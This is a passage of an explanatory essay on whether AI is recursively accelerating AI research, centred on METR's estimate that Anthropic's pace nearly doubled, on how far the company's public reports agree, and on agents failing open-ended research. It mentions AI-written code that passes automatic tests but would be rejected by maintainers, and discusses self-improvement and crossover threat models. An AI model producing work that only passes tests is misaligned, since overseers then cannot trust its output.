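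A doubled pace becomes an explosion only if the faster progress causes a further speed-up. A few months earlier, Cunningham and colleagues and Naam had both judged the feedback loop too weak to do this. METR saw no limit on algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next twelve months, and thought there was a significant risk of further acceleration. It wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

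### Eighty percent of the acceleration is not eighty percent of the progress

METR's guess is that AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase in Anthropic's pace of research, which doesn't mean that AI does 80 percent of the research. If Anthropic is moving 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80 percent of that is 0.72. Without AI's added help, Anthropic would still be moving 1.18 times as fast as before.

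The table applies the same 80 percent to METR's main estimate and to the two figures that would not have surprised it.

| Pace, compared with before October 2025 | Pace without AI's added help | How much AI multiplies the pace | Share of current progress due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 times | 18% |
| 1.9 times | 1.18 times | 1.6 times | 38% |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times | 53% |

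These figures leave out whatever help Anthropic's researchers were already getting from AI before October 2025. The last column also doesn't mean that AI could make 38 percent of the progress by itself, since progress would presumably fall by far more than 62 percent if every researcher left.

### Whether Anthropic's own documents disagree

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez, the company plans by then to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

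In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

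"Less than 2" is an accurate but poor description of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. METR also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

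In September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, a technical document about the model's abilities and risks. In the card, the company reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi. METR's figure of 1.9 six weeks later is mostly consistent with this, because METR measured the whole speed-up, whatever the cause, while Anthropic considered only the part due to AI. If that part is 80 percent, AI multiplies the pace by about 1.6, which agrees with the September card.

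Anthropic's card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic hadn't released. METR also had newer data. Someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that there had been one jump, with the Mythos models, and no lasting change in pace.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, would not accept this reconciliation. According to thezvi, she read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She could well be right, since each of these figures could be above or below 2 given its uncertainty.

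In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, the company said it had met the threshold, judging by the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), who describes both statements in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that they can both be true because only the card is about one existing model. But the filing is partly a forecast, so it isn't independent confirmation that the pace had already doubled.

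### Research that the agents could not do

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested AI agents on research where no automatic score could guide them. The research questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not have seen the answers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, designed experiments, wrote and ran the code, and drew conclusions. The researchers who wrote the two papers then judged the results.

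The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. A second run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. Salvaggio reports that the agents used feedback poorly and kept going when an approach was plainly not working. They were bad at deciding which hypotheses to consider and what evidence would settle the question.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way. Opus 4.8 was also older than the internal models METR studied. Still, the result fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about AI speeding up their work mainly by assisting them, not by doing research alone. An assistant that codes brilliantly but has poor judgement can make a team much faster if someone else makes the judgements.

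Even in programming, work that passes an automatic test may not be good enough to use. In March, METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known collection of programming problems. This is a good reason to treat "well-specified tasks" as a serious limit on the November findings. Anthropic may be improving its models twice as fast only at work that a computer can grade.

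Counting discoveries would avoid some of these problems. In an August note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for a speed-up caused by language models. No company can redact such records, and a discovery is worth more than a test score. But the records omit methods that companies keep secret, and a run of new theorems would mainly be evidence that AI helps mathematicians. Of the three kinds of discovery, better algorithms are most directly connected to building better AI.

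### Shorter rounds, and a rule to lengthen them

Ord had suggested asking companies how long their training rounds take. METR's assessment gives a rough indication. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October. That is about one every month or two, much faster than a human generation. But the training runs may have overlapped, and some may have been further work on the same underlying model. The dates also don't show that each model helped to build the next.

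On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a rule about these rounds. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes later models more capable, though safety work can continue. Amodei also wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has separately moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which describes these plans, objects that nobody outside the company can verify the dates and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work.

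Waiting before using a new model to develop the next one lengthens generation time but does not reduce loop gain. If a new model arrives every two months and would otherwise help with the next one immediately, a 14-day wait makes each generation about a quarter longer, and a wait of 60 to 90 days at least doubles it. The real slowdown would be smaller because researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait. Even so, people would have more time to examine each model before using it to develop its successor.

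### Where the "self" is

Salvaggio asks what "self" means in recursive self-improvement. He quotes a technical paper's remark that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". In programming, the signal is whether the code passes a test. But nobody has such a test for whether a research question is worth asking, so a model that gets better at code may not get better at choosing questions.

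Salvaggio also thinks that a closed loop would go wrong. Agents that are copies of one model tend to settle on the same tasks and ideas, and without new information they only amplify what they already have. He uses a microphone's feedback howl, which Ord used to illustrate growth, as an example of a signal turning into noise.

This is a strong objection to the idea of a machine rewriting itself in isolation. It applies less to Anthropic as it works now, because people keep supplying new questions and throwing out bad results. If METR is right, a loop that includes people has already sped up considerably. The self-improving system is currently the whole company, including its staff, models and computers, much as Engelbart planned for his laboratory.

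The division of work in late 2026 looked roughly like this:

| Part of the work | Who mostly did it |
|---|---|
| Writing code | AI, at least at Anthropic |
| Building and running an experiment | AI could do all of it in the two cases Kirgis and colleagues tested |
| Well-defined research tasks of a few days | AI could do some at OpenAI, often with a person stepping in |
| Checking results | Automatic tests where they existed, people elsewhere |
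| Deciding what evidence would settle a question | People |
| Giving up on a failed approach | People |
| The most important contributions to training a model | People, with AI's help |
| Setting research priorities | People |

How long people will keep doing the work in the lower rows is very uncertain. Salvaggio cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who predicted in November that AI as good as the best human researchers was a couple of months away. Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's own ratings and got nearly full automation by the end of 2027, as thezvi reports. More than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, were more tentative in a September paper. According to Exame, they noted that some extrapolations show AI doing months-long research projects by mid-2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher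 by March 2028. In February, METR's Thomas Kwa published a simple model that predicted 99 percent automation around 2032.

Todd's method is the easiest to question. Claude's share of the work rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, but companies hand over the easiest work first, so the last quarter of the work could take far longer to automate than the first.

The point at which human augmentation becomes machine self-improvement depends on the definition used. Chollet argues that there is no such point, because civilisation has always improved itself and AI is one more part of it. By late 2026 there was clearly weak recursion, which is Hyperdimensional's term for a technology being an important input to better versions of itself.

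Strong recursion, in which an AI system develops its successor by itself, had not begun. Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future. Yudkowsky's argument would still apply if AI made every design decision and a person only approved the budget, because the improved system would still be doing the next round of design work.

Bostrom's crossover, when a system contributes more to its own improvement than people do, falls in between. On METR's main estimate, AI was responsible for about 38 percent of Anthropic's current progress, which is short of the crossover. If AI's share of the acceleration stayed at 80 percent, Anthropic would reach the crossover once its pace was about 2.7 times the earlier level. People might still be choosing the experiments at that point.
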